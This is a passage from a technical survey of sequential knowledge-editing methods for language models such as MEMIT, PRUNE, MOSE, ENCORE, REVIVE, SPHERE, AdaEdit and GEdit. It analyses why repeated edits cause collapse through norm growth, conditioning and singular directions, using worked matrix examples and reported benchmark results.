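The same substitution shows a bigger problem. The largest singular value cancels out of both remaining terms of the bound, because each contains κ̂ divided by ‖W‖, and κ̂ is a multiple of ‖W‖. Suppose W has singular values between 0.5 and 20, so κ = 40, and an edit has an E₁₁ of size 0.1. Then γ is 0.8, κ̂ is at most 50, and the first term is at most 50 × 0.1/20 = 0.25. If the largest singular value doubles to 40 while the smallest stays at 0.5, the condition number doubles to 80 and κ̂ is at most 100, but the first term is still at most 100 × 0.1/40 = 0.25.

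For an update of a given absolute size, the bound depends on the smallest singular value. Ma and colleagues found that the smallest singular value barely changes while the largest grows, so their measurements don't imply that the 201st edit is more dangerous than the first. The later edit would be more dangerous if the updates grew along with the matrix, and Gupta and colleagues did find that ROME's updates grow as edits accumulate. But the condition number doesn't explain why the updates grow.

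The condition number also stays the same when all singular values grow by the same factor. A rival explanation is therefore based only on the matrix's size. Liu and colleagues derive that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared norm of the edited matrix grows exponentially with the number of edits.

PRUNE also does not guarantee a low condition number. The matrix W = [10 0; 0 1] has a condition number of 10. Adding an accumulated update of [0 0; 0 −0.99] gives [10 0; 0 0.01], which has a condition number of 1,000. PRUNE leaves this update unchanged because its only nonzero singular value, 0.99, is well below the threshold of 10.

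PRUNE can even increase the condition number. If W = [10 0; 0 10] and the accumulated update is [0 0; 0 −30], the edited matrix has singular values of 10 and 20 and a condition number of 2. With α = e, PRUNE shrinks the update's singular value from 30 to about 11.1. The bottom-right entry of the edited matrix becomes about −1.1, and the condition number rises to about 9.

These are constructed cases. In the LLaMA-2 experiments, PRUNE did keep MEMIT's condition number much lower, because the increase came from the largest singular values. In practice, PRUNE softly limits the spectral norm of the accumulated update, and it lowers the condition number only as long as edits leave the small singular values unchanged.

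### Experiments that hold the singular values down

If large singular values were the main problem, any method that shrank them should help about equally. Cai and Cao (2024) tested this in *O-Edit*, using MEMIT on Mistral-7B. They reduced the spectral norm of the accumulated update in four ways: shortening the search for the target value, setting random entries to zero, removing random directions, and scaling down each update. They compared these with their editor, O-Edit+, which makes each update perpendicular to the main directions of earlier updates and of the model's gradients on Wikipedia text. The score is the average of reliability (their term for efficacy), generalization and locality on CounterFact.

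| Method | Norm, 500 edits | Score, 500 edits | Norm, 1,500 edits | Score, 1,500 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 168 | 0.32 | 681 | 0.10 |
| Four simple reductions | 102–109 | 0.36–0.42 | 355–367 | 0.11–0.13 |
| O-Edit+ | 109 | 0.65 | 361 | 0.52 |

At nearly the same norm, O-Edit+ scored about four times as high as the simple reductions after 1,500 edits. Cai and Cao conclude that reducing the norm is necessary for successful sequential editing but not sufficient. Their data support the claim that it is not sufficient. To show that it is necessary, they would need to rule out an editor that works despite a large norm, and their comparison doesn't include an attempt to make one. They did not match PRUNE's norm to the others, but in their main experiment PRUNE raised MEMIT's score after 1,500 edits from 0.10 to 0.27, which was better than the simple reductions and worse than O-Edit+.

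Several of PRUNE's designers later abandoned trimming an added update. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) write that PRUNE, RECT and similar methods "only marginally extend the scope of editing". Their replacement, MOSE, multiplies the weight matrix W from the left by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the outputs without stretching them. RW has the same singular values as W, so the condition number, spectral norm and Frobenius norm stay the same after any number of edits.

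MOSE chooses R to preserve the outputs for old keys and bring the outputs for new keys close to their targets. It puts the current outputs in a matrix A and the desired outputs in a matrix B, with a weight on the old keys. It then computes the singular value decomposition BAᵀ = UΣVᵀ and sets R = UVᵀ, the orthogonal matrix that brings RA closest to B. An orthogonal matrix can't lengthen an output, so MOSE can only approximate a target that is longer than the current output.

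Keeping the singular values constant does not by itself protect any fact. The matrix R = [0 1; 1 0] swaps the two entries of every output. Applied to [2 0; 0 1], it gives [0 1; 2 0]. The condition number is still 2, but the key (1, 1) now returns (1, 2) instead of (2, 1), and nearly every other stored value is also wrong. Xu and colleagues used random orthogonal matrices to show that the norm and condition number of a Llama-3 matrix stay constant, but this operation would scramble what the matrix stores. Any protection MOSE gives must therefore depend on which rotation it uses. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) likewise contrasts PRUNE, which limits the size of the update's singular values, with a method that protects the matrix's dominant singular directions.

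*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* reports that Llama-3-8B recalled 98.9% of its CounterFact edits after 4,000 edits with MOSE, compared with 78.9% with PRUNE. On the harder part of ConceptEdit, the figures were 78.6% and 63.0%, and MOSE's locality was only 68.6%. About a fifth of the concept edits failed with MOSE even though the condition number had not changed. Some of them may never have succeeded, since concepts are harder to edit than facts, and only a test immediately after each edit could separate those from edits that were later lost.

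MOSE's advantage over PRUNE is hard to attribute to conditioning. MOSE also picks a layer for each edit, based on how strongly the layers respond to the fact, and changes the two neighboring layers. When Xu and colleagues restricted it to one fixed layer, it performed worst of the three versions they tried. Spreading edits over different layers reduces the number made to any one matrix, which could help an additive editor too. And because MOSE keeps the norms unchanged along with the condition number, its success would equally support the view that the matrix grows too large.

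## The view that the matrix grows too large, and norm penalties and caps

A larger matrix generally produces longer output vectors. Gupta and colleagues argue that the long outputs of a few edited layers eventually outweigh everything else the model computes. Their paper first appeared in February 2025 as *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* and was later retitled *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*. It introduced ENCORE (Early stopping and Norm-Constrained Robust knowledge Editing), which adds a norm penalty to MEMIT and ends the search for each target value early.

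### Influence in the residual sum

Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer L, this vector is a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + … + a_L) + (m_1 + … + m_L)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector, and a_i and m_i are the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer i. The edited matrix produces m_i in the layers that receive edits.

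The model normalizes h_L before converting it into word probabilities, so each term's influence depends on its length relative to the others. If the sum consists of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, rescaling the sum to length 1 gives each a component of 0.71. If one vector grows to length 10, its component rises to 0.995 and the other's falls to 0.10, although the second vector hasn't changed. Gupta and colleagues prove more generally that as one vector in a sum grows, the length and direction of the sum approach those of that vector.

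The same thing happens inside the model. Each later block normalizes the residual stream before using it, so when layer 8's outputs have large norms, layer 9 also receives a weaker signal from layers 1 to 3.

Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". In their account, the growing norm helps edits succeed because it lets the edited layers override the rest of the model. After enough edits, this also suppresses information needed for other tasks. They present the link to lost general abilities as a hypothesis.

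### Growth in Llama-3-8B

In one test of the idea, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each edited 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, changing layers 4 to 8. The norm of the edited matrices rose with every update, ending at more than 10 times its original value with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit. The matrices in other layers kept their original norms.

They then ran the models on 30,000 Wikipedia examples and measured the length of each block's output as a share of the total length of all outputs. Layer 8's share rose from 1% to almost 40% with MEMIT and to 7% with AlphaEdit. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%.

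The AlphaEdit figures show that the matrix norm is a poor measure of influence. Layer 8's share rose from 1% to 7%, so its output must have become at least seven times longer, unless the other outputs shrank. But the matrix norm only doubled. The Frobenius norm combines thousands of singular values, while an update can concentrate its effect on a few directions. For example, a matrix with 4,000 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of about 63. Raising one of them to 110 only doubles the norm, but makes outputs along that direction 110 times longer.

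AlphaEdit's projection should also have left outputs for ordinary Wikipedia text nearly unchanged. One possible reason it didn't is that edits to layers 4 to 7 change the keys that reach layer 8, so those keys no longer match the sample used to build the projection. Small errors in the projection may also have added up over 100 updates.

### The ENCORE update

ENCORE adds a third term to MEMIT's objective. Let the columns of K_0 be the keys whose outputs should stay the same, the columns of K_1 the keys of the current batch, and the columns of V_1 their target values. The new matrix Ŵ minimizes

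λ_p‖ŴK_0 − W_0K_0‖² + ‖ŴK_1 − V_1‖² + λ_n‖Ŵ − W_0‖²

where all norms are Frobenius norms. The first term penalizes changes to old outputs, the second penalizes errors on the new facts, and the third penalizes any change to the weights. The constants λ_p and λ_n set how much the first and third terms count.

Writing Ŵ = W_0 + ΔW and R = V_1 − W_0K_1, which is the correction that the batch requires, and setting the derivative to zero gives

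λ_p ΔW K_0K_0ᵀ + (ΔW K_1 − R)K_1ᵀ + λ_n ΔW = 0

Collecting the terms in ΔW gives the update:

ΔW = RK_1ᵀ(λ_pK_0K_0ᵀ + K_1K_1ᵀ + λ_nI)⁻¹

Without λ_nI, this is MEMIT's formula. The extra term adds λ_n to every eigenvalue of the matrix before inversion. This has little effect on large eigenvalues, but it stops small ones from producing very large entries in the inverse. EMMET's addition of 0.1 to the diagonal works the same way.

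For Llama-3-8B on CounterFact, Gupta and colleagues set λ_p to 15,000 and λ_n to 20. If K_0K_0ᵀ is an average over sampled keys, like C in ROME's formula, and we ignore the batch's own keys, then in a direction where the average squared use is 1, the penalty raises the eigenvalue from 15,000 to 15,020 and shrinks the update by 0.1%. Where that average is 0.01, the eigenvalue rises from 150 to 170 and the update shrinks by 12%. Where it is 0.0001, the eigenvalue rises from 1.5 to 21.5 and the update shrinks by 93%.

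The norm penalty mainly suppresses changes along directions that ordinary text hardly uses, where MEMIT's preservation term allows large changes because they barely affect the sampled outputs. The penalty also makes the update fall further short of the target values. Gupta and colleagues note that a very large λ_n would preserve general abilities indefinitely but make editing impossible.

### The original matrix or the current one

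The limit on accumulated change depends on what W_0 means after the first batch. Gupta and colleagues define it as the original matrix and say the penalty acts on change from "the original weight values". But if W_0 stayed the original matrix throughout the formula, each result W_0 + ΔW would contain only the latest batch. The final model would then store about 100 of the 10,000 facts, whereas MEMIT with the penalty reached 85.7% efficacy over all of them. For sequential editing, W_0 must be replaced in the formula by the matrix left by the previous batch.

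The penalty alone could still refer to the original matrix. If W_c is the current matrix and R = V_1 − W_cK_1, the solution would be

ΔW = [RK_1ᵀ − λ_n(W_c − W_0)](λ_pK_0K_0ᵀ + K_1K_1ᵀ + λ_nI)⁻¹

The added term pulls the accumulated update back towards zero, but the published solution doesn't contain it. The published penalty therefore restrains only the individual steps. A step of a given size incurs the same penalty however far the matrix has already moved from its original weights, so the total change can keep growing with the number of steps.

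With a pull towards the original weights, the formula above would remove the entire accumulated update at once in any direction that neither ordinary text nor the current batch uses. This would erase anything earlier edits had stored there. Preventing this would require adding the keys of earlier edits to K_0.

### Early stopping

ENCORE's other component limits the target value. Editing methods usually keep searching for this value well after the model first gives the new answer. In tests on 1,000 single edits, Llama-3-8B assigned edited facts an average probability of 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.99 with EMMET, compared with 0.49 for facts learned in pretraining.

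Most-probable early stopping (MPES) ends the search once the new answer is the most probable next token for every version of the prompt, including those with random text in front. It lowered the average probability to 0.41 with MEMIT and 0.61 with EMMET. Gupta and colleagues also added a small, tuned number of extra steps, such as one for ENCORE on Llama-3-8B with CounterFact. MPES cut MEMIT's time per edit on Llama-3-8B from 8.7 to 3.3 seconds.

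They justify the rule as a remedy for overfitting, but it probably limits growth too. A shorter search usually moves the target value less, which makes R and therefore ΔW smaller. In Cai and Cao's experiment on Mistral-7B, shortening the search reduced the norm but barely improved the score, which suggests that a shorter search is not enough by itself.

### Results after 10,000 edits

The table gives overall CounterFact scores at the end of the run.

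| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 50.1 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 57.2 | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 71.9 | 74.9 | 74.5 |
| ENCORE (both) | 73.7 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 61.9 | 56.7 | 69.2 |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 72.8 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| EMMET | 66.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| EMMET with early stopping | 74.4 | 77.4 | 73.4 |

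On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT scored 50.1, which is typical of a collapsed model, and adding the penalty made it a working editor. With the penalty alone, however, fluency stayed about as low as with plain MEMIT. On GPT2-XL, where MEMIT had not collapsed, the penalty barely changed the overall score.

ENCORE's small lead over the penalty alone deserves little weight. Gupta and colleagues report two baseline scores for EMMET on Llama-2-7B, 74.3 and 76.3, which differ by as much as early stopping adds to ENCORE's score on Llama-3-8B.

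EMMET with early stopping but no norm penalty also scores slightly higher than ENCORE on both Llama models, so a norm penalty is not the only way to retain 10,000 edits. The evidence for ENCORE is stronger on general abilities, which it kept near their original level throughout the run. The penalty brought most of this benefit on Llama-2-7B, while Llama-3-8B needed both components. But each of the six tests had only 100 questions, so the standard error is up to five percentage points per test, which could hide modest losses.

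ENCORE's locality on Llama-3-8B was 60.1, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 89.8 for the unedited model. The two experiments may not have used the same records, but a gap that large suggests that editing substantially damaged the model's recall of facts about similar subjects, even though its general abilities remained intact.

On ZsRE, MEMIT didn't collapse on Llama-3-8B, and the penalty lowered efficacy from 96.5 to 90.4 and generalization from 90.3 to 84.6, while locality stayed at about 49. But on Llama-2-7B, the penalty raised generalization from 74.3 to 84.1. The best penalty strength, λ_n, ranged from 10 to 40 across models and datasets. A user would have to tune it before knowing how many edits the model will eventually receive.

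These results support the influence view only in part. ENCORE kept the lengths of the layers' outputs close to their original distribution, and its edits succeeded far more often than MEMIT's on Llama-3-8B. If edits needed the norm to grow, limiting that growth should have made them fail. These editors therefore seem able to work without it, as Gupta and colleagues also conclude. It is harder to say whether the growth caused the collapse, because λ_nI changes the direction of the updates as well as their size.

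### Why the penalty helps some editors less

The penalty did not transfer well to other base editors. Gupta and colleagues tried it with EMMET on Llama-2-7B at two strengths. At λ_n = 20, which gave the best editing score, the overall score fell from 76.3 to 74.1 and general abilities got worse. At λ_n = 100, which gave the best general abilities, those abilities were about the same as without the penalty, and the overall score fell to 72.6.

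They leave the theoretical reason open, but it probably lies in EMMET's objective. Gupta and colleagues designed EMMET to match its targets exactly, so a penalty can't shrink its updates by allowing some error, as it can with MEMIT. The penalty can only favor smaller updates among those that fit the batch exactly, and the smaller ones do more damage to the outputs for ordinary keys. EMMET's locality fell from 58.1 to 54.4 and 53.7 at the two penalty strengths, which is consistent with this explanation.

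AlphaEdit's matrices doubled in norm even though its objective already includes a norm term. Its projection confines updates to little-used directions, where ENCORE's penalty acts most strongly. A stronger penalty would therefore shrink nearly all of an AlphaEdit update, including the part that stores the new fact.

### Caps on changes to the weights

A penalty makes large changes costly, whereas a cap forbids them. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) applied a cap to ordinary fine-tuning before ROME existed. The goal was to teach a model some modified facts while keeping the unmodified ones. Enforcing a limit on the loss for all unmodified facts would be expensive, so the method limits the distance from the original weights θ_0 instead. It minimizes the loss on the modified facts subject to

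‖θ − θ_0‖ ≤ δ

The cap keeps the weights near θ_0, where the loss on unmodified facts should stay low because it changes continuously with the weights. The bound δ is an absolute distance, measured in any suitable norm. A very small δ protects the unmodified facts but leaves too little room to learn the modified ones. Continuity doesn't determine how small δ must be, so it has to be chosen by experiment.

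Meng and colleagues used a version of this cap as a baseline for ROME. They fine-tuned one output projection and, at each gradient step, clamped every weight to within ε of its value before the edit. The limit is the same for all weights, so a weight near zero can still change by many times its own value.

A cap on single entries also leaves room for large changes to the whole matrix. In GPT2-XL, the matrix has 1,600 × 6,400 entries. Increasing every entry by ε produces a change with a spectral norm of 3,200ε, while changing every entry by ε with random signs produces one of only about 120ε. The same cap allows changes that differ by a factor of about 27 in their greatest effect on an output. If the user measures each new edit from the weights left by the previous one, the permitted range also shifts with every edit.

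In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues replaced the hard cap in their fine-tuning baseline with weight decay, a soft penalty that usually pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their original values. They found that the best strength depended heavily on the number of edits, because "more edits require higher-norm edits", so they tuned it for 10,000 edits to GPT-J. The resulting model recalled nearly all the new facts but had low locality.

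Some of the growth may therefore be needed to store more facts rather than a sign of damage, in which case a fixed limit that suits 100 edits could be too tight for 10,000.

### Caps on changes to the target value

The released code for ROME and MEMIT also contains a cap that acts before the weight update. During the search for a target value, gradient descent adjusts a vector that the code adds to a starting vector. If the added vector's length exceeds a set multiple of the starting vector's length, the code scales it back to that limit. The starting vector is the feed-forward output at the subject's last token in ROME and the residual stream at the last edited layer in MEMIT. With a multiple of 0.75 and a starting length of 10, the added vector can't be longer than 7.5, so their sum can't be longer than 17.5.

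This clamp doesn't cap the weight update itself. For ROME's rank-one formula, the Frobenius norm of the update is

‖ΔW‖ = ‖v_new − v_old‖ · ‖C⁻¹k‖ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The clamp limits only the first factor. If an error in the code brings the denominator close to zero, as happened with ROME's disabling edits, a modest change in the value can still produce a very large update.

The reference length is also poorly suited to sequential editing, because the code takes it from the current model. If earlier edits have doubled the starting vector's length from 10 to 20, the same multiple of 0.75 permits a change of 15 instead of 7.5. The clamp allows larger changes as the outputs grow, so it can't stop that growth.

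## The view that edits damage particular singular directions, and methods that protect them

A norm penalty or a cap limits how far the weights move, but mostly doesn't depend on what the matrix already does in the directions that change. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* argues that the direction of a change matters more than its size. It claims that a model's general abilities depend on the few singular directions that the matrix stretches most, and that edits gradually corrupt them. The paper introduced REVIVE, a post-hoc regularizer that removes the part of each update that involves these directions. The editors SPHERE, AdaEdit and GEdit also select directions, but from different matrices.

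### Tests of the dominant directions

Any matrix is a sum of singular components:

W = σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ + … + σ_ru_rv_rᵀ

Here v_i and u_i are the input and output directions for σ_i, the i-th largest singular value. REVIVE defines the "energy" of a group of components as the sum of their singular values.

In the first experiment, feed-forward matrices in Llama-3-8B were rebuilt from only their largest singular components. The components with 5% of the energy, at most 205 of the 4,096 in a matrix, restored about 62.6% of the model's original performance on four language tasks. But at least three of the tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses in the right format could keep a similar share of its score.

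A second test divided the components into ten bands of equal energy and added noise to one band at a time. The noise mapped the band's input directions to random outputs and had the same Frobenius norm for every band. Noise in the top two bands sharply lowered performance, while noise in the bottom three did little or no harm. Noise on the output directions gave similar results.

However, bands of equal energy contain different numbers of directions. If the top band has 100 and the bottom band has 900, the same total noise changes the output for each top direction three times as much as for each bottom direction. Some of the apparent fragility may come from concentrating the noise in fewer directions.

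The third test tracked the singular directions while MEMIT wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B in 20 batches. Performance fell rapidly after batch 10. By batch 20 the model had collapsed, and its leading singular directions were nearly orthogonal to the original ones. A combined measure of the top 10% of the energy dropped sharply only after about batch 15, when performance was already falling.

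This rotation can occur without any damage to the original directions. Suppose W = diag(10, 5, 1), the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An update that adds 30 to the third diagonal entry gives diag(10, 5, 31). The leading singular direction moves from the first axis to the third, so its similarity to the original falls from 1 to 0, even though the matrix still maps the first axis exactly as before. Any large enough update can have this effect, so the test can't distinguish damage to the dominant directions from growth in other directions.

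### How REVIVE filters an update

REVIVE works as follows for each update:

1. The base editor computes ΔW as usual.
2. REVIVE decomposes W and finds the smallest k for which (σ_1 + … + σ_k)/(σ_1 + … + σ_r) ≥ τ.
3. It calculates α_ij = u_iᵀΔWv_j for every pair of directions. This number measures how strongly the update sends input direction v_j to output direction u_i.
4. It sets α_ij to zero if i or j is at most k, and rebuilds the update from the rest.

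If the columns of U_k and V_k are the first k output and input directions, the result is

ΔW_safe = Σ_{i>k} Σ_{j>k} α_ij u_iv_jᵀ = (I − U_kU_kᵀ) ΔW (I − V_kV_kᵀ)

The main experiments use τ = 0.1. In Llama-3-8B, this protects at most 410 of the 4,096 output directions and the same number of the 14,336 input directions.

The paper's main text uses the original W for the decomposition, but its implementation notes describe decomposing the current W again before each update. The choice matters if an edited component becomes larger than the protected ones. After the edit to diag(10, 5, 31), decomposing the original matrix would still protect the first axis, while decomposing the current one would protect the third axis, which contains the edit, and let the next update change the first. Such a switch apparently did not happen in the reported test with MEMIT, where the leading directions stayed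 aligned with the original ones throughout.

### REVIVE after 10,000 and 20,000 edits

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B with batches of 100 facts. Each cell gives the score after 10,000 edits without REVIVE, after 10,000 with it, and after 20,000 with it. (The longer ZsRE run ended at 19,086 edits.)

| Base editor | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | ZsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
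| MEMIT | 55.0 / 84.6 / 79.7 | 48.1 / 62.2 / 56.9 | 0.1 / 83.5 / 84.1 |
| RECT | 54.9 / 80.0 / 76.8 | 50.6 / 63.1 / 60.5 | 0.0 / 84.2 / 79.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9 / 90.1 / 87.2 | 52.3 / 60.2 / 57.7 | 90.6 / 93.4 / 92.6 |

With REVIVE, the models kept an average of 86% of their general abilities after 10,000 edits. Without it, those abilities fell to nearly zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and RECT, and collapsed after 8,000 with AlphaEdit.

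Protecting the dominant directions preserved general abilities far better than it preserved locality. On CounterFact, locality fell from 89.7 in the unedited model to 56.9 after editing. A ruined model scores about 50, so the edited model has lost most of its ability to tell related facts apart.

REVIVE also works with MEND, raising its ZsRE efficacy from 0 to 81.2 after 1,000 single edits to GPT-J. On CounterFact, efficacy was 86.6 but generalization was only 50.8, so many edits did not carry over to paraphrases.

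In layer 3 of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits without REVIVE raised the Frobenius norm of the edited matrix from 105.51 to 20,946.66. With REVIVE, the norm reached only 163.47, and most of that rise came in the first 2,000 edits. Without REVIVE, the norm grew 199-fold while the sum of the absolute weights grew less than sixfold, so the growth must be concentrated in a small share of the entries.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* treats this as confirmation that protecting the dominant directions also stops abnormal growth. But REVIVE limits the size of the changes as well as their location, so its success, like MOSE's, is equally consistent with the view that the matrix grows too large.

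In GPT-J, the filter should remove little from a randomly oriented update, at most about an eighth of the sum of its squared entries. That hardly explains a final norm 128 times smaller. Either MEMIT's updates lie mainly along the protected directions, or removing a small part of each update interrupts a cycle in which a distorted matrix leads to ever larger updates.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions, or shrinking ordinary updates to the same norm, would help separate these explanations. The paper reports neither control. Cai and Cao's comparison at nearly equal norms suggests that direction matters, but O-Edit+ doesn't protect the dominant directions of W.

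### SPHERE and the angles between rows

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, begin with the rows of the edited matrix. They scale each row to length 1, which gives a set of points ŵ_i on a sphere, and measure how tightly the points cluster:

E = Σ_{i≠j} 1/‖ŵ_i − ŵ_j‖^s

This "hyperspherical energy" is unrelated to REVIVE's energy. With s = 2, two rows at right angles add 0.5 to it for each ordering of the pair, while two rows 10 degrees apart add about 33. In 5,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B with six editors, drops in performance coincided with rapid changes in this energy.

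Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the damage:

|ΔV| ≥ (ΔHE/K)²

Here ΔV is the total squared change in the outputs for old keys, ΔHE is the change in energy, and K depends on the original matrix. The theorem assumes that updates are small and that the old keys are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that cover every input direction. ΔV is then the squared Frobenius norm of the update, so by the theorem, a large change in energy requires a large update.

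The converse doesn't hold. The energy, like the singular values under MOSE, can stay constant while nearly every output changes, for example if all the rows rotate together.

The method that follows from this analysis, SPHERE, doesn't control the energy directly. It finds the principal directions of the rows, which are the eigenvectors of WᵀW and thus the input singular directions of W. The columns of U are the fewest leading directions whose squared singular values make up a share η of the total. SPHERE then weakens the update along them:

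ΔW_SPHERE = ΔW(I − αUUᵀ)

Liu and colleagues set η to 0.5. They set α to 0.5 for AlphaEdit and 0.8 for other editors, so SPHERE leaves 50% of the change along the protected input directions with AlphaEdit and 20% with the others. REVIVE removes all of the change along protected input directions and also protects the output directions.

Adding SPHERE to AlphaEdit raised CounterFact efficacy from 4.4 to 52.9 after 15,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction, so a score from chance alone would be close to zero. Locality was 5.0 with SPHERE, 0.6 with AlphaEdit alone and 18.1 before editing. On ZsRE, where AlphaEdit alone still worked, SPHERE raised efficacy only from 86.6 to 90.0.

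SPHERE also maintained performance on four general tasks in the Llama-3-8B run. But Liu and colleagues limited their Qwen2.5-7B experiments to 5,000 edits because further updates caused severe collapse with every method. This suggests that SPHERE delays collapse on this model but doesn't prevent it.

### AdaEdit and the components of the update

AdaEdit examines the singular directions of the update and ignores those of the edited matrix. Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, found that keeping only 20% of the entries of MEMIT's updates did not hurt editing in a 500-edit test on Llama-2-7B. They concluded that most of each update is redundant and that the redundant parts interfere with one another. AdaEdit reduces them in four steps:

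1. Decompose ΔW into singular components and keep only the r largest.
2. In each remaining u_i and v_i, keep the k entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Rescale these vectors to their original lengths.
4. Rebuild the update from the new vectors and the original singular values.

AdaEdit also computes the target values from feed-forward outputs alone, because these overlapped less between facts than values based on the whole layer.

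*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu and colleagues) describes AdaEdit as a method that discards small singular components. This is true of its first step, but that step has no effect on a single-fact update, which has only one component. Li and Chu edited 3,000 facts one at a time in their main experiment, so any benefit there must have come from the other steps or from the different target values.

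Because of the rescaling, AdaEdit doesn't shrink a single-fact update either, but it does change the update's direction. For example, if u = (0.8, 0.6) and k = 1, the second step gives (0.8, 0) and the third gives (1, 0), which has the same length as u but points 37 degrees away from it.

On Llama-3-8B, AdaEdit scored almost the same as AlphaEdit after 3,000 CounterFact edits (97.3 vs. 97.2 for efficacy and 68.2 vs. 68.5 for locality). After 5,000 edits, it did better on three of five general benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two. These results show that AdaEdit can work over a few thousand edits, but not that removing redundancy is better than AlphaEdit's projection.

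### GEdit and the directions of the keys

GEdit uses the matrix's input keys to choose which directions to protect. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collect about 10 million keys from Wikipedia text and compute their covariance to measure how much the keys vary along each direction. They protect the fewest leading directions that account for a set share of the total variance, for example 85%.

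If the columns of M span all the other input directions, the update is

ΔW = RK_1ᵀM(Mᵀ(K_1K_1ᵀ + μD̄)M)⁻¹Mᵀ

As in ENCORE's formula, K_1 contains the new keys and R the corrections they require. D̄ combines the average key with the variation outside the protected directions, and μ sets the strength of the penalty on disturbing either. Because of the final Mᵀ, the update has no effect on any part of a key that lies in the protected directions. This resembles AlphaEdit's projection, except that GEdit selects directions by their cumulative share rather than by comparing each one with a fixed cutoff.

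GEdit also adjusts μ, the strength of the penalty, to each edit. Liu and colleagues show that a single MEMIT edit achieves a fraction ℰ/(1 + ℰ) of the intended correction, where ℰ = kᵀC⁻¹k/μ is the edit's "editability" and C describes the ordinary keys, as in ROME's formula. A key along directions that ordinary keys use heavily has a low kᵀC⁻¹k and is harder to edit. With μ = 1, an edit achieves 95% of its correction if kᵀC⁻¹k is 20, but only 67% if it is 2. Lowering μ to 0.1 for the second edit raises it to 95%. Within the unprotected directions, GEdit similarly uses a weaker penalty for hard edits and a stronger one for easy edits.

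However, the penalty is weakest for the edits most likely to disturb existing facts. The complete block on the main key directions limits this risk but doesn't protect facts whose keys lie partly outside them.

Liu and colleagues tested GEdit over 10,000 edits on three models, with batches of 1, 20 and 200 facts and in different orders. They report that GEdit had high efficacy and locality in every setting, while each existing method that doesn't account for this geometry collapsed or degraded severely in at least one. They also gave the competing methods a term that protects the keys of earlier edits, so GEdit's advantage doesn't come from that term alone.

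### The same update under different methods

A small example shows how much these operations differ. Let W = diag(10, 5, 1), as before, and let the first edit be ΔW = diag(2, 0.5, 30). With the settings from the experiments, REVIVE and SPHERE protect only the first axis. PRUNE uses the natural logarithm, and AdaEdit keeps two components.

| Method | Part of the spectrum | Operation | Resulting update |
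|---|---|---|---|
| PRUNE | Largest components of the update | Shrinks those above 10 | diag(2, 0.5, 11.1) |
| AdaEdit | Smallest components of the update | Removes them | diag(2, 0, 30) |
| REVIVE | Largest components of W | Removes changes to their inputs and outputs | diag(0, 0.5, 30) |
| SPHERE, α = 0.8 | Largest components of W | Weakens changes to their inputs | diag(0.4, 0.5, 30) |

PRUNE shrinks the entry of 30, which the other three methods leave unchanged. REVIVE removes the 2, although it is small compared with the 10 already there. AdaEdit removes only the 0.5, the smallest part of the update. REVIVE and SPHERE would also differ on an update that sends the third input to the first output, which REVIVE would remove and SPHERE would leave unchanged.

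GEdit has no row because the directions it protects depend on the keys. A direction contributes strongly to a model's outputs if W stretches it a lot or if the keys have large components along it, so the singular values of W alone don't fully determine which directions matter. If typical keys have a component of 1 along the first axis and 20 along the third, they produce outputs of 10 and 20, so the third axis contributes more even though W stretches it least. GEdit would probably protect the third axis, while REVIVE would allow the update of 30 there.

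### When a new fact needs the protected directions

The main objection to all these methods is that storing a new fact may require changing the directions they protect. Suppose an edit must change the output for the key (0.6, 0, 0.8) by (3, 0, 4). With C = I, ROME's update achieves this exactly. If the first axis is protected, REVIVE removes the first entry of the correction and ignores the first entry of the key, so the output changes by only (0, 0, 2.56). SPHERE with α = 0.8 changes the output in the required direction, but by only 71% of the required amount.

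GEdit can compensate because it applies the protection while solving for the update. If it protected the same input axis and μ were close to zero, it would achieve the full correction using only the key's third entry. However, protecting some directions can enlarge the changes in the others. In this case, the update's Frobenius norm would rise from 5 to 6.25, and if the key's third entry were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the norm would be 50.

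REVIVE's ablation supports the objection. The table shows how CounterFact scores after 10,000 edits with MEMIT and REVIVE change as the protected share of the energy increases.

| τ | Llama-3-8B efficacy | Llama-3-8B generalization | Llama-3-8B locality | GPT2-XL efficacy | GPT2-XL generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94.5 | 86.0 | 59.7 | 91.9 | 80.7 |
| 0.10 | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 | 90.8 | 77.2 |
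| 0.20 | 94.6 | 78.4 | 66.2 | 83.1 | 67.0 |
| 0.30 | 88.9 | 67.6 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 57.3 |

As protection increases on Llama-3-8B, generalization (giving the new answer to paraphrases) falls well before efficacy (giving it to the original prompt). Locality improves, perhaps partly because weaker edits interfere less with related facts. GPT2-XL, the smallest model, loses 19 points of efficacy across the range of protection levels.

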